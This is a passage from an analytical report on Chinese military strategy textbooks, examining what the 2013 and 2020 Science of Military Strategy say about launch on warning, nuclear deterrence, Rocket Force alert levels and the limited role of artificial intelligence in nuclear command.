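In March 2015 Kulacki read page 175 as a statement that the PLA intended to deal with its fear of a first strike, if necessary, by launching on warning. He described "the shift to a launch-on-warning posture dependent on early warning systems" as the most troubling Chinese response to American programs. He wrote that it was unclear whether China would begin keeping warheads on its missiles in peacetime, but that if it did, the risk of an accidental or mistaken launch would rise significantly.

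The short version on the group's blog, *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* (Kulacki, 2015), was less consistent. Kulacki wrote at the start that China's military "may increase alert levels", but by the end he described "a Chinese decision to rely on early warning technologies". AMS's strategists had not reported a decision. Chase, reading the same page a few months later, wrote only that they had discussed the possibility of such a posture.

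In late November 2017 Kulacki met some of the book's authors and asked them about it, and they discussed it mostly among themselves. They told him that by "can" they had meant that China could launch before its missiles were destroyed and still keep its no-first-use pledge. They had not meant that China had the technical ability to launch on warning, and they had not been announcing an intention to adopt such a policy. They explained that AMS does not assess China's technical capabilities or announce the leadership's policies.

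Kulacki wrote that the conversation confirmed his original report. It did confirm his 2017 summary of the report, that China "could" put its weapons on high alert. It did not confirm the "shift" he had described in 2015, because a view about what the pledge permits does not show that China changed its posture.

The 2013 Science of Military Strategy says China "can" launch on warning "when conditions are in place". Its authors' explanation that "can" meant only that such a launch is permissible fits some of the wording better than the rest. The phrase about conditions concedes that they might not be in place, which supports the authors' denial that China already had the capability. But the next sentence states that an early launch accords with no first use, so if "can" meant only that, the book says the same thing twice. The phrase also seems out of place in a sentence about whether an act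 would break a promise. One possible reply is that a launch on a false alarm would break the pledge, so good sensors are part of what permits the launch. Even so, the book does more than call launch on warning permissible. It gives reasons to adopt it, saying that it would save missiles and improve the force's ability to retaliate.

The people who wrote the book are the best witnesses to what they meant by an ambiguous word, and their description of AMS's role agrees with what is known of it from other sources. But the interview took place four years after publication, and Kulacki's article is the only account of it. He does not identify which of the book's 35 writers he met or indicate whether any of them drafted page 175. The scholars he met were also speaking to a foreigner about a subject on which their own book recommends keeping opponents guessing, including about the timing of a counterattack.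 They may have been entirely candid, but an outsider cannot check.

More importantly, the authors could speak only for AMS. They told Kulacki that they wrote for the rest of China's defense establishment and its political leaders, and had not considered the effect on foreigners. If so, page 175 is advice to the people who would make the decision. The authors can explain what they recommended, but not whether the CMC accepted it or what the missile force then planned. Kulacki's sources thought that the main alternative, a much larger arsenal, would be slow and expensive to build, because China would have to produce more plutonium and might have to resume nuclear testing. An early-warning system, which China has since built, must have looked like the cheaper way to protect the force.

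### Informatization at the core

On page 148, the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for capabilities that would make an early launch possible. It says that the development of nuclear forces should for now have informatization "as its core" (*wei hexin*), and that China should strengthen command and control, strategic early warning and rapid response. It also calls for missiles that are better able to survive an attack, move and get through enemy defenses. The stated purpose is to make the nuclear deterrent more credible.

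Kulacki's 2015 report quotes this sentence but omits the words on early warning, which appear in the Chinese text and in the separate set of translated passages. Those words are the most important part of the sentence for his argument, because a country that planned only to ride out an attack would have much less need for early warning.

This does not show that the PLA had chosen launch on warning. Rapid response also helps mobile missiles leave their bases before an attack and fire soon after it, before the enemy finds them. And the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says only that China "should" (*ying*) do these things.

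Xi Jinping had asked for something similar while AMS was still writing the book, which the authors told Kulacki took 18 months. On December 5, 2012, about a year before the book appeared, Xi addressed the missile force after hearing a report on its work. He told the force to become "informationalized" and to speed up the creation of a duty system "on a high level of alert, able to fight at any time". The speech is in *Important Selected Works on National Defense* (Xi 2014), a collection that the PLA's General Political Department printed for officers at regimental level and above, with a warning to handle it with care.

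The speech carries more authority than the book because Xi gave it as chairman of the CMC. It lends the 2015 reading of a higher alert some support that page 175 alone does not. But in the published highlights, Xi does not mention early warning or launching before an attack lands, and he does not say whether nuclear or conventional missiles should be on alert. The missile force had many more conventional missiles than nuclear ones, and a conventional brigade could meet his demand while all nuclear warheads stayed in storage.

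Neither the 21 passages that the Union of Concerned Scientists published nor Chase's two essays mention artificial intelligence in nuclear command. The absence is most telling on page 148, where the 2013 Science of Military Strategy lists early warning, command and rapid response as needs of the nuclear force. Software might one day assist with all three, but the text calls only for informatization. Pages 234 and 235, as Chase describes them, also suggest no role for a machine in advising the leaders who would order a counterattack. Kulacki and Chase chose their material for its bearing on nuclear weapons, so both could have missed a remark about intelligent technology in another chapter.

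## What the 2020 textbook says about deterrence and nuclear counterattack

AMS's SMS 2013 says that China could fire nuclear missiles before an enemy's warheads landed. NDU's SMS 2020 does not describe such a launch, but it does call for the Rocket Force to have a constant high state of alert and warning of incoming missiles, which together come close to a description of launch on warning.

Both requests appear in chapter 20 (pp. 381–390), on the Rocket Force. The theory behind them is in chapter 8 (pp. 126–141), on strategic deterrence. *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), from the Washington research institute CSIS, presents that chapter in Chinese and English side by side. Readers need the Chinese because the English translation contains errors on points that matter for nuclear weapons.

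### How deterrence works on an opponent

NDU's strategists treat strategic deterrence as a form of military struggle. A country shows its strength, and its resolve to use that strength, until the opponent expects to lose more than it could gain and gives way. This costs less than fighting and gives the country more flexibility. Deterrence targets the opponent's "psychological, cognitive, and decisionmaking systems", so China tries to influence what enemy leaders fear, expect and decide.

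Deterrence requires strength, resolve and a way to communicate both. Strength includes population, economy and technology, but its core is armed force, and NDU considers deterrence without strength a bluff. An enemy that doubts China's resolve will also take its weapons less seriously. Communication is necessary because a missile cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

Deterrence also requires the opponent to reason in roughly the same way as China and to want to avoid war and limit damage, and China can't control whether that is so. NDU's textbook concedes that deterrence is unlikely to work on leaders who would fight to the death at any cost. It therefore tells officers to study the psychology and habits of the opponent's individual decision-makers.

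According to the 2020 textbook, the best time to apply pressure is while the opponent is still weighing its options. Suppose a foreign government is debating whether to send aircraft carriers toward Taiwan during a crisis. A Chinese show of force might persuade it not to send them. Once the ships have sailed, the government would have to back down in public.

The Chinese term for deterrence, *weishe*, is broader than the English word. NDU's strategists use it for compelling an opponent to act as well as for dissuading it from acting, and they apply it in wartime too. They count a "surgical" strike in a local war as strategic deterrence, so when a PLA writer recommends an action "for deterrence", fighting may already have begun.

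### Five kinds of deterrence and three levels of nuclear threat

NDU's 2020 textbook lists five kinds of deterrence that China should concentrate on: nuclear, conventional, space, information and people's war. Space deterrence relies on the ability to disrupt or destroy satellites and to attack from orbit. Information deterrence threatens the computer networks on which power, finance and transport depend. People's war is Mao's idea of mobilizing the whole population against an invader. The textbook still ranks it with nuclear weapons as one of China's two basic means of deterrence.

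The 2020 textbook calls for commanders to combine these means and aim them at a stronger enemy's weak points. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), which covers Chinese texts from 2017 to 2022, offers a possible reason. It says new military technology had unsettled older ideas of deterrence so much that China could no longer be confident of deterring an attack with nuclear or newer weapons.

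NDU's 2020 textbook acknowledges that nuclear threats have limits. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that a country can hardly use them in war, and using them against a nuclear-armed enemy invites retaliation. Both problems make the threat less believable. Advanced conventional weapons are easier to control, and the textbook says the gap in combat effect between them and nuclear weapons is narrowing. For example, an enemy may find it easier to believe that China would fire an accurate conventional missile at an airfield than that it would start a nuclear war over that airfield.

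The chapter divides nuclear deterrence into three levels. At the maximum level, a country with more and better weapons threatens to disarm its opponent in one massive first strike. CSIS's English translation omits the word "disarm", which distinguishes this level from other large attacks. At the minimum level, a country with a few weapons threatens cities. Mao Zedong had something like this in mind in 1958, when he told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany (Zhang 2026, in *China's Nuclear Buildup*). At the medium level, a country uses a "sufficient and effective" force (*zugou, youxiao*) to threaten damage that the opponent could not bear.

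The textbook does not place China at any of these levels. Later in the chapter, however, it says that China is building a reasonable and sufficient strategic force and that its deterrence must be effective. The same two Chinese words define the medium level, so NDU probably sees China as at or approaching that level. According to Zhang, many people in Washington regard the present buildup as a break with minimum deterrence, but NDU's officer-students may never have learned that minimum deterrence was the goal.

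China's government promises to keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security", but this is different from the minimum level on NDU's scale. It depends on what security requires, so it can rise. A country could keep the promise with forces at the medium level of NDU's scale.

### Self-defense, limited, flexible, effective

NDU's strategists sum up Chinese thinking on deterrence in four words: self-defense, limited, flexible and effective.

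"Self-defense" means that China does not attack unless attacked. Most of the passage contrasts China with the United States, which NDU accuses of using deterrence to dominate other countries and of adopting a strategy of pre-emptive strikes. China is supposed to use deterrence only when forced to by others. This is more a political claim than a military instruction, and an officer could not derive a launch procedure from it.

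CSIS's English translation contains a serious error in the explanation of "flexible". The translation commits China to "the basic principle of self-defense and pre-emptive measures", but the Chinese text has *houfa zhiren*, striking after the enemy has struck, which is close to the opposite. An American officer who read only the English might conclude that NDU teaches pre-emption.

Even when translated correctly, *houfa zhiren* leaves China a good deal of freedom over when to use force. The NDU textbook says China has the right to use military means at any time if someone violates its territory, challenges national unity or threatens its development interests. The most obvious challenge to national unity would be a move toward independence by Taiwan. China could therefore call a military response *houfa zhiren* even if its opponent had taken only a political step.

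The goals of being "limited" and "effective" are in tension. NDU's 2020 textbook warns against an arms race and cites the Soviet Union, which built weapons without regard to what it could afford. But the textbook also says that emphasizing only the limit would be one-sided. It quotes Mao's advice to have some nuclear weapons, keep them few and make them good, and it stresses making them good.

The 2020 textbook says that nuclear forces must be able to retaliate effectively, and that conventional strategic forces must protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests. This is the chapter's clearest statement of what China's nuclear weapons are for, and it gives them a narrower role than conventional strategic forces.

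The standard of effective retaliation does not specify a number of warheads. A force that meets it one year can fall short the next without losing any warheads if an opponent builds better interceptors or becomes better at destroying missiles on the ground. Zhang uses this logic to explain China's growth from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620. He argues that Chinese leaders had sized the older force against the Soviet Union, and that it no longer met their standard once the United States became the main adversary. NDU's wording would allow that growth, particularly as the 2020 edition leaves out limits on force size that the 2017 edition contained. The wording does not prove that the growth was only defensive, because a government that wanted a larger arsenal for other reasons could use the same words.

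### Eight ways of applying pressure

A deterrent threat has to take some visible form, and NDU's strategists list eight.

| Method | Examples in chapter 8 |
|---|---|
| Creating an atmosphere of war | Leaders' statements, mobilization orders, air-defense drills, evacuation of civilians |
| Displaying advanced weapons | Parades, weapons tests, live firing, tours for foreign visitors |
| Holding military exercises | Open, secret or half-secret exercises aimed at a specific threat |
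| Adjusting deployments | Massing troops, sending missiles and aircraft carriers forward, moving nuclear weapons |
| Raising combat readiness | Public announcement of a higher readiness level, more patrols, local mobilization |
| Information attacks | Jamming of satellites, radars and data links; cyberattacks; replacement of television programs |
| Restrictive operations | Closing areas of sea and sky, close-in patrols, threats to shipping and air routes |
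| Warning strikes | A small precision attack on an isolated military or political target |

The NDU textbook lists the methods roughly in order from talk to force, but it does not require commanders to follow that order, so a crisis could begin with jamming. Commanders can use one method alone or combine several.

The textbook lists nuclear weapons first among the advanced weapons worth displaying, and it includes live detonations among the ways to display them. This may not mean a nuclear test, since the list also includes precision-guided and space weapons, and China stopped nuclear testing in 1996.

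NDU's 2020 textbook describes a warning strike as a response to a serious provocation. The strike should hit a target where civilians won't be harmed and be small enough not to start a war. These conditions rule out a nuclear warhead, as does China's no-first-use pledge. But the textbook suggests using "strategic and campaign" missiles, and an adversary's radar operators cannot tell whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. NSI (2024), an American research company, describes a similar idea in an older manual for China's missile force, which proposes firing an intercontinental missile with a non-nuclear warhead. NSI calls such ideas potentially reckless and attributes them to Chinese confidence that a crisis will stay below the nuclear threshold.

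### Moving nuclear weapons as a signal

NDU's 2020 textbook lists moving nuclear weapons as its last example of adjusting deployments, after massing troops and positioning supplies forward. It says China can maneuver land-based, sea-based or air-based strategic nuclear weapons when a threat is growing and a crisis may break out. The Chinese word for "air-based" is *kongji*, which refers to aircraft. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's machine translation mistakenly has "space-based", which would be *tianji* in Chinese. Space-based nuclear weapons would be in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids.

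If several dozen mobile launchers left their garrisons in western China during a standoff over Taiwan, the move could be a signal, an attempt to hide from an attack that Beijing expects, or preparation to fire. In each case, an American analyst with satellite photographs would at first see the same trucks on the same roads. The analyst would also have to guess whether the launchers carried warheads, since China normally stores warheads separately.

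In NDU's theory, a deterrent signal works only if the opponent understands it. Near the end of the chapter, the strategists tell officers to make China's aims, resolve and limits clear to the enemy, directly or through a third party, and to say what the enemy would get in return for changing course. Yet they also recommend mixing the real with the false in deployments. They want exercises to leave the opponent unable to tell whether it is watching routine training or the start of a war, because they expect the uncertainty to cause panic.

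An opponent that can't tell whether a conventional operation is a drill or an invasion may well hesitate. If it is equally unsure why nuclear launchers are moving, it could decide to strike them before it loses track of them. The NDU textbook warns in general terms that commanders must control the intensity and pace of deterrence and leave room for unexpected events, but it gives no separate rules for nuclear movements.

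The passage is also hard to reconcile with the older AMS book, in which AMS's strategists wrote in 2013 that China would not use its nuclear deterrent against non-nuclear military activity. NDU's strategists require only a growing threat and a possible crisis, and both can arise without any nuclear threat. A difference between two institutions' books is not evidence of a policy change, and NDU's strategists may have meant the list as a general inventory of what states do. But an officer who studied only SMS 2020 would not learn from chapter 8 that China reserves nuclear signals for nuclear threats.

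### Attacking an enemy's warning and command systems

Information attacks carry a different danger because China would be interfering with the other side's systems. NDU's strategists describe military and civilian teams attacking the enemy's command, early-warning, air-defense and missile-defense systems. They present these attacks as a way to deter, so China could launch them before a war.

Some of these systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. American infrared satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missile launches, and some American communications satellites carry orders to both kinds of forces. An attack meant to disrupt a conventional operation near Taiwan could therefore also weaken the American ability to detect or answer a nuclear attack. American officers would have to consider that China might intend this. In 2018 the United States announced that it might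 consider nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

The NDU textbook does not separate nuclear from conventional systems in this passage or tell officers to leave any system alone, but most of its examples are regional and conventional. They include drones that imitate a large approaching force, jamming of maritime satellites, and interference with early-warning aircraft, which look for planes and ships, not intercontinental missiles. The most likely setting is a conventional fight near China's coast. Only the opening sentence, which refers to "early warning" and "anti-missile" systems without qualification, is broad enough to include the systems that protect the United States from nuclear attack.

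The 2020 textbook's section on information deterrence says that the source of an attack is hard to identify and that its targets and scope can easily spread because networks connect everything. The textbook does not apply this point to nuclear warning, where it would matter most. An American planner reading chapter 8 has grounds to worry about attacks on American sensors, much as AMS's strategists worried in 2013 about conventional attacks on China's nuclear missiles.

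China's worry about missile defense gives it a particular motive to disable the interceptors' radars, since more of its surviving missiles would then get through. Disabling them early in a crisis would also look like preparation for a Chinese first strike.

### What chapter 20 asks of the Rocket Force

In Chapter 20, which covers the missile force, NDU's strategists say they want the Rocket Force to integrate its nuclear and conventional missiles, combine mobile launchers with silos, respond quickly and survive an attack. They call for a "lean and effective" nuclear force, a phrase the Chinese government used in its 2006 defense white paper.

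Integrating nuclear and conventional brigades lets them share training, roads, communications and sometimes missiles, such as the DF-26, which can reach Guam and carry either type of warhead. Integration also makes it harder for an enemy to attack one kind of force without hitting the other. NSI recounts warnings from American analysts that the United States might accidentally destroy nuclear weapons while attacking conventional ones, and so turn a limited war nuclear. NSI reports that Chinese sources strongly suggest China did not mix the forces to shield its conventional missiles. The risk of accidental escalation is the same whatever China's motive.

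A mobile launcher survives by hiding, but it has to leave its base in time and stay in contact with its commanders. A missile in a silo has a fixed connection to headquarters and can fire quickly, but the enemy knows exactly where it is. An attacker facing a force with both has to find the mobile launchers and also destroy the silos before their missiles launch.

NDU published the book in August 2020, just as this combination was becoming much more important. China has since built about 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The silos would complicate an attack even without launch on warning. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each silo would need about 640 warheads, and if China left some of the silos empty, many of those warheads would destroy no missiles.

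"Lean" is harder to reconcile with China's later nuclear buildup. The U.S. Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. That arsenal would still be small next to the American or Russian one, and the NDU textbook gives no maximum size for a lean force, so the word barely limits how large the force can be.

### Does high alert mean launch on warning?

The 2020 NDU textbook calls for a constant high state of alert (p. 383), describes counterattacking after an enemy attack (p. 384), and calls for warning of incoming missiles (p. 388, which also contains a sentence on intelligent technology). Neither these passages nor a separate section on strategic early warning (pp. 217–219) calls for the Rocket Force to launch before impact.

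The textbook can be read as supporting launch on warning, partly because silos can't be moved. If a warning comes 20 minutes before impact, a crew can drive a mobile launcher to a shelter, but the surest way to keep a missile from being destroyed in its silo is to launch it. High alert would make that possible, and early warning would provide the time. On this reading, the textbook calls for every part of a launch-on-warning system and did not need to name it.

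Chinese policy when the book was published lends this some support. China first promised to improve strategic early warning for its nuclear forces in its 2015 defense white paper. The Carnegie Endowment thought at the time that this promise mattered more than the paper's renewal of no first use. The government repeated the promise in 2019, and Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) reports that some people in the Chinese military had begun to argue for launch on warning. On August 3, 2020, the month NDU published its textbook, Kyodo News' *China can launch nuclear counterattacks within minutes* (2020) described a paper by a former Chinese officer. He wrote that China could detect an enemy's nuclear missiles and counterattack within minutes, before they landed, a claim that NDU's strategists do not make.

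More recent evidence comes from equipment, including the early-warning system that the U.S. Defense Department links to launch on warning. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń 2026), a Polish analysis, argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about a change in doctrine than its warhead count does. This argument is reasonable for the Rocket Force today, but it is a poor guide to what NDU meant in 2020, because a country can acquire a capability after its textbooks are printed, and can have one without deciding to use it.

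The case for riding out an attack begins with page 384 of the textbook. A force that rides out an attack still needs warning so that leaders and crews can take shelter, and warning can also alert missile defenses. The high alert, like the one Xi asked for in 2012, may apply to conventional missiles. It would also help nuclear units fire soon after an attack.

NDU's silence is also some evidence, though weaker than it first appears. The AMS book already contained a launch passage, which had drawn the attention of RAND, an American research institute, so NDU could have taught the idea in 2020 with little embarrassment if it had wanted to. But NDU has never had to repeat what AMS writes, and officers can learn to keep missiles ready without learning when the leadership would fire them.

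The sentence on page 384 is unclear about what counts as an "attack." It permits launch on warning if an attack begins when the enemy fires, as AMS's strategists assumed, but rules it out if an attack begins when the warheads explode. The second meaning is more natural in a chapter so concerned with surviving an attack, and it agrees with the old Chinese practice of sheltering first and retaliating later.

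The text as NDU wrote it is therefore slightly better read as meaning that the Rocket Force would ride out an attack before retaliating. But Chapter 20 would prepare the force either to do that or to launch before the attack lands. An officer trained on it would know to keep the missiles ready, watch for an attack and wait for the order, but not whether that order might come before the first explosion.

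## What the 2020 textbook says about intelligentization and command

The 2020 NDU textbook does not mention nuclear weapons in its main discussion of artificial intelligence, which comes some 200 pages before the Rocket Force chapter. Yet artificial intelligence is an obvious thing to recommend for a Rocket Force on constant alert, whose commanders would have a great deal of data and very little time as they watched for incoming missiles.

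### Seven pages on a young field

The discussion is in section 6 of chapter 9, a chapter on military struggle in new domains, and takes up seven of the book's 452 pages (pp. 174–180). NDU's strategists make claims for unmanned systems, offer five lines of guidance, and list questions that they leave unanswered. They describe the field as in its infancy. In the chapter on deterrence, by contrast, they sort nuclear threats into levels and name eight ways of applying pressure.

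The section has little on command, and its material on unmanned systems doesn't make up for that. An unmanned aircraft has nobody aboard, but an officer on the ground can still steer it and make every decision about it, so the PLA could buy thousands of them without changing who makes the decisions. Software at a headquarters could change what a commander believes about a battle, and therefore what he orders, even if every vehicle kept its crew. This software matters much more for nuclear weapons than unmanned systems do.

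The word "intelligentization" is also loose. In his essay for the Jamestown Foundation, Wuthnow defines it as a phase of modernization that includes artificial intelligence, robotics, big data, nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons. By that definition, a new glide vehicle counts as intelligentization even if its guidance computer is ordinary. AMS had recommended glide vehicles to the missile force in 2013 simply as a way to get past American interceptors. A Chinese text that calls for more intelligentization may therefore mean faster missiles rather than artificial intelligence, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding sentences.

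### Still an informatized war

The 2020 NDU textbook's chapter on war planning refers to a "rapid development of military intelligentization" (p. 185). However, the war it describes is still an informatized local war, one that is acquiring intelligentized features.

Page 342 of the textbook describes mechanization as the foundation of military technology, informatization as the leading stage, and intelligentization as the direction in which the PLA should go. These stages overlap, and a missile launcher could combine all three: an engine that moves it, a data link that connects it to headquarters, and perhaps one day a program that plans its route. The program would be useless without the data link, which is itself of little help if the launcher breaks down. Officers also debate in signed articles how the stages fit together, but page 342 shows that NDU did not think the PLA could skip one.

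Most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop, according to the Jamestown Foundation essay. The new chapter on joint logistics calls for "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities", which presumably include delivery drones and software that predicts when a unit will run out of fuel. NDU's strategists clearly wanted officers in every branch to think about intelligentization, but they were vaguer about how it would change the officers' own job.

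### Command in the chapters on decision and control

If NDU had a settled view of what machines may decide, it would belong in the chapters on strategic decisions (from about p. 53), war control (p. 245) and operational guidance (p. 262). Wuthnow compared the 2020 edition with the previous one, and none of the changes he reports in these chapters concerns what machines may decide.

In the chapter on strategic decisions, NDU added a consideration for whoever drafts the military strategic guidelines, the "strategic layout" of forces and resources. The drafters should balance what they commit to the main theater against what they keep for other regions. Software could help, for instance by estimating how long it would take to move a division from the Indian border to the coast opposite Taiwan. But how much risk to accept on the Indian border is a political judgment, and Wuthnow describes nothing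 in the addition that would give machines a role in it.

NDU introduces multi-domain integrated joint operations in the chapter on operational guidance. These operations are probably the best practical argument in the book for intelligentized command, because a staff that has to synchronize so many kinds of operation will soon have more reports than it can read. However, Wuthnow does not report NDU making this argument.

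A new section on strategic reconnaissance and early warning (pp. 217–219) bears more directly on nuclear forces. The NDU textbook calls these operations a "cornerstone of national security" and describes how the PLA collects, processes and distributes intelligence so that leaders can make strategic decisions. The Chinese word for intelligence in this section is *qingbao*, which means information about an enemy. English also uses "intelligence" for *zhineng*, the quality that a clever person or program has. Artificial intelligence is well suited to processing large amounts of *qingbao* quickly, but "intelligence processing" in a translated Chinese textbook does not refer to artificial intelligence.

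The NDU textbook connects intelligentization with control over the force in one place, the section on wartime political work. It warns that enemy psychological warfare and attempts at "inciting defections" have become "increasingly intense" in informatized and intelligentized wars. In response, it recommends unifying the thinking of the participants, keeping party organizations strong and controlling the news, and it suggests making more active use of social media such as WeChat and Weibo. The concern is whether officers will stay loyal when the enemy can reach them through their phones. The section's main points, as Wuthnow lists them, do not include whether officers should believe what a program tells them.

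### The sentence on page 388

The 2020 NDU textbook discusses nuclear forces and artificial intelligence together on page 388, in the Rocket Force chapter. Right after calling for warning of incoming missiles, it tells the Rocket Force to "actively use intelligent technology" for asymmetric checks.

The word "checks" comes from the China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation engine, and the Chinese phrase behind it is probably *feiduichen zhiheng*, a common expression in PLA writing. *Zhiheng* means to check an opponent by holding it in balance, and "asymmetric" means doing so by targeting its weak points instead of matching its strengths. If that is the phrase, NDU is asking the Rocket Force to use intelligent technology to offset a stronger enemy's advantages. An English reader could easily take "checks" to mean verification instead, and conclude that the Rocket Force should use artificial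 intelligence to check whether a missile warning is real. If that reading were correct, the sentence would be the most important one in the book for anyone worried about machines in nuclear command.

| Possible claim | Support on page 388 |
|---|---|
| The Rocket Force should look for uses of intelligent technology | Direct |
| The aim is to offset a stronger opponent's advantages | Direct, if the Chinese is *feiduichen zhiheng* |
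| Software should help to judge missile warnings | Weak: the call for warning comes just before |
| Nuclear units should use the technology, as well as conventional ones | Unclear: the Rocket Force has both |
| Software should advise leaders on whether to retaliate | None |
| Software may order or carry out a nuclear launch | None, and the top leadership reserves that decision |
| A program exists or has a deadline | None: the sentence is an instruction to make progress |

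The only reason to link the sentence to missile warning is its position, which is poor evidence in this part of the book. Chapter 20 is about building the Rocket Force, and such chapters list requirements one after another, so neighboring ones may be unrelated. The word "asymmetric" also fits missile warning badly. The United States has had warning satellites and radars for decades, so China would be catching up with an American strength by building the same kind of system.

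Other uses fit better, such as a program that plans the movements of mobile launchers so that they cross open ground when no foreign satellite is overhead. Another program could identify an aircraft carrier in a satellite image and pass its position to a conventional missile brigade. Both would help a weaker force against a stronger one without playing any part in the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The route planner would still matter for nuclear deterrence because it would make launchers harder to find.

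Most of the service chapters received a similar line in 2020. If NDU's editors wanted every service chapter to mention intelligentization, the Rocket Force chapter would contain such a line whether or not anyone had thought about nuclear command.

The sentence on page 388 doesn't exclude a role in warning or command. An officer could cite it equally well in a proposal for software to judge missile tracks or for better decoys, so it is a poor guide to which of them the Rocket Force has pursued.

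### Is intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm"?

*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) presents SMS 2020 as much more radical, calling it "a decisive doctrinal turn". Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration who works on military innovation, argues that the book makes intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict" and codifies artificial intelligence, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations as essential to Chinese strategy. He cites the textbook as a whole, without page numbers, so readers have to look for the supporting passages themselves.

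Several passages in the 2020 textbook support Mayer's claim, if he means only that NDU expects artificial intelligence to shape future wars. The strongest is in the postscript, where the editors call the shift to intelligentization the "major trend in the form of warfare" (p. 452). The textbook also describes intelligentization as the direction of development (p. 342) and says it is developing rapidly (p. 185), and the service chapters repeat the demand for it. NDU also deleted a warning about technology traps from the 2017 edition, which suggests that its strategists had become more confident about new technology.

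The 2020 textbook describes intelligentization as in its infancy, which is hard to reconcile with calling it the dominant paradigm. The book gives informatization the leading role on page 342 and still names the type of war after it on page 185. NDU's term for the dominant way of fighting is "multi-domain integrated joint operations", which doesn't refer to artificial intelligence. The changes from the previous edition also suggest that intelligentization isn't dominant. The new edition is ten pages longer, and logistics was the only subject that gained a chapter of its own. Wuthnow, who had read both editions, concluded that the new one was "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy.

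"Codifies" claims too much as well, since NDU's textbook is teaching material and cannot bind a commander.

Western armed forces favor mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Mayer writes that SMS 2020 accepts the need for flexibility but presents artificial intelligence as a way to speed up centralized decisions, and that the technology may let senior leaders watch operations in detail. This is plausible because the missile force's video network already let Beijing watch distant brigades, and software that summarized a thousand such feeds would let a small group there supervise far more units.

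The argument may not come from the textbook, however. Mayer supports it with an article by Fravel, which he dates to 2022 in the text and 2020 in his list of references, and he quotes nothing from NDU. The textbook's section on artificial intelligence contains too little about command to settle the question either way. The technology could also have the opposite effect and make a commander less dependent on Beijing, because a brigade whose links to headquarters have failed could use its own software to choose targets and routes.

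Mayer's argument implies less change for nuclear weapons than it seems to. The top leadership already makes every decision on nuclear use, so it has no authority to take back from lower levels. Faster analysis would affect the advice those leaders receive and how quickly they receive it. Mayer mentions deterrence and escalation in general terms but does not discuss nuclear command.

Mayer also writes that party control may lead the PLA to build ideological filters into military software, either in the training data or in what the programs are allowed to recommend. NDU's section on wartime political work shows how seriously its strategists take party control during a war. But the measures Wuthnow lists from that section apply to people and the news, and Mayer himself makes the inference that such control would extend to training data. If he is right, this could be serious for nuclear command,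 because a program trained to avoid unwelcome conclusions might give leaders the assessment of an incoming missile that they hoped for.

Parts of the article are more about China in 2025 than about the book. Mayer expects the PLA to use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model that did not exist in 2020, for research, wargaming and decision support. He also writes that artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task, "is framed as an extension of intelligentization, not as an ethical dilemma", but his source is a Chinese journal article from 2024. Neither point shows what NDU was teaching in 2020.

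### What the silence is worth

Section 6 of chapter 9 does not mention nuclear weapons, and page 388 does not mention nuclear decision-making. How much a reader should conclude from these omissions depends on how likely NDU was to leave something out even if it were true.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Rocket Force is developing software to judge missile warnings. The textbook won't describe such a program if it doesn't exist, and even if it does, secrecy would probably keep it out, say nine times in ten. The analyst multiplies the odds of one to one by 0.9 (the chance of no mention if the program exists) and divides by 1 (the chance if it doesn't), which gives a probability of about 47 percent. Finding no mention of the program in the seven pages therefore lowers the estimate by about three points.

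An analyst might also want to know whether NDU was teaching officers that artificial intelligence should advise leaders on nuclear retaliation. A principle like that belongs in a textbook. If NDU held it, there might be only a 20 percent chance that the textbook would leave it out. Since the textbook doesn't mention it, an initial estimate of 50 percent would fall to about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but the omission is stronger evidence here than in the previous case.

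SMS 2020 does not address whether software should ever advise on nuclear use, and this silence is more informative than it would be in a more cautious book. The book openly discusses both artificial intelligence and nuclear operations, including moving nuclear weapons in a crisis and attacking an enemy's early-warning systems. Censorship of either subject therefore cannot explain why it keeps the two apart. The omission is more telling still in chapter 9, which lists unanswered questions but not this one, although asking it would reveal no program and commit nobody to anything.

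They may still have had a reason to avoid the subject. In 2013, AMS's strategists recommended that China stay ambiguous about the timing of a nuclear counterattack, and discussing software that speeds up decisions would invite questions about timing. NDU may also cover the subject in lectures that accompany the book. Either possibility could make the true chance of omission much higher than two in ten, which would weaken the inference.

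The book's age also limits the inference. NDU finished the text before language models that draft plans for commanders were in general use, so nothing can be inferred from their absence. Machine translation can also hide relevant passages. A search of the English text for "artificial intelligence" will miss a passage where the engine wrote "smart" or "intelligent", and a search for "intelligence" will return many pages about reconnaissance.

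Section 6 contains no rule that a human being must decide on a nuclear launch. A foreign reader might misread this omission as permission to automate, but NDU's strategists were writing for officers who already knew that only the top leadership can order nuclear use. An explicit rule becomes necessary once software starts to prepare the decision, and the textbook contains no guidance on that situation.

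## What changed between the 2017 and 2020 editions, and what translation distorts

Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, of the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, compared the Chinese texts of the 2017 and 2020 editions of NDU's textbook. In *Unmasking the Devil in the Chinese Details* (January 2022), they counted more than 1,200 edits, or between two and three per page. Because NDU was revising its own textbook, the comparison shows what its editors chose to keep, change or cut.

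Wuthnow compared the same two editions a year earlier and reported mostly additions. For instance, the chapter on war operations now covers ten kinds of operation instead of eight, and one of the new ones is maneuvering at sea far from home. He reported no change in what the book teaches about nuclear weapons. The two comparisons don't conflict, because a new section appears in the table of contents, while the nuclear edits are mostly missing sentences and words that a reader finds only by comparing the editions line by line.

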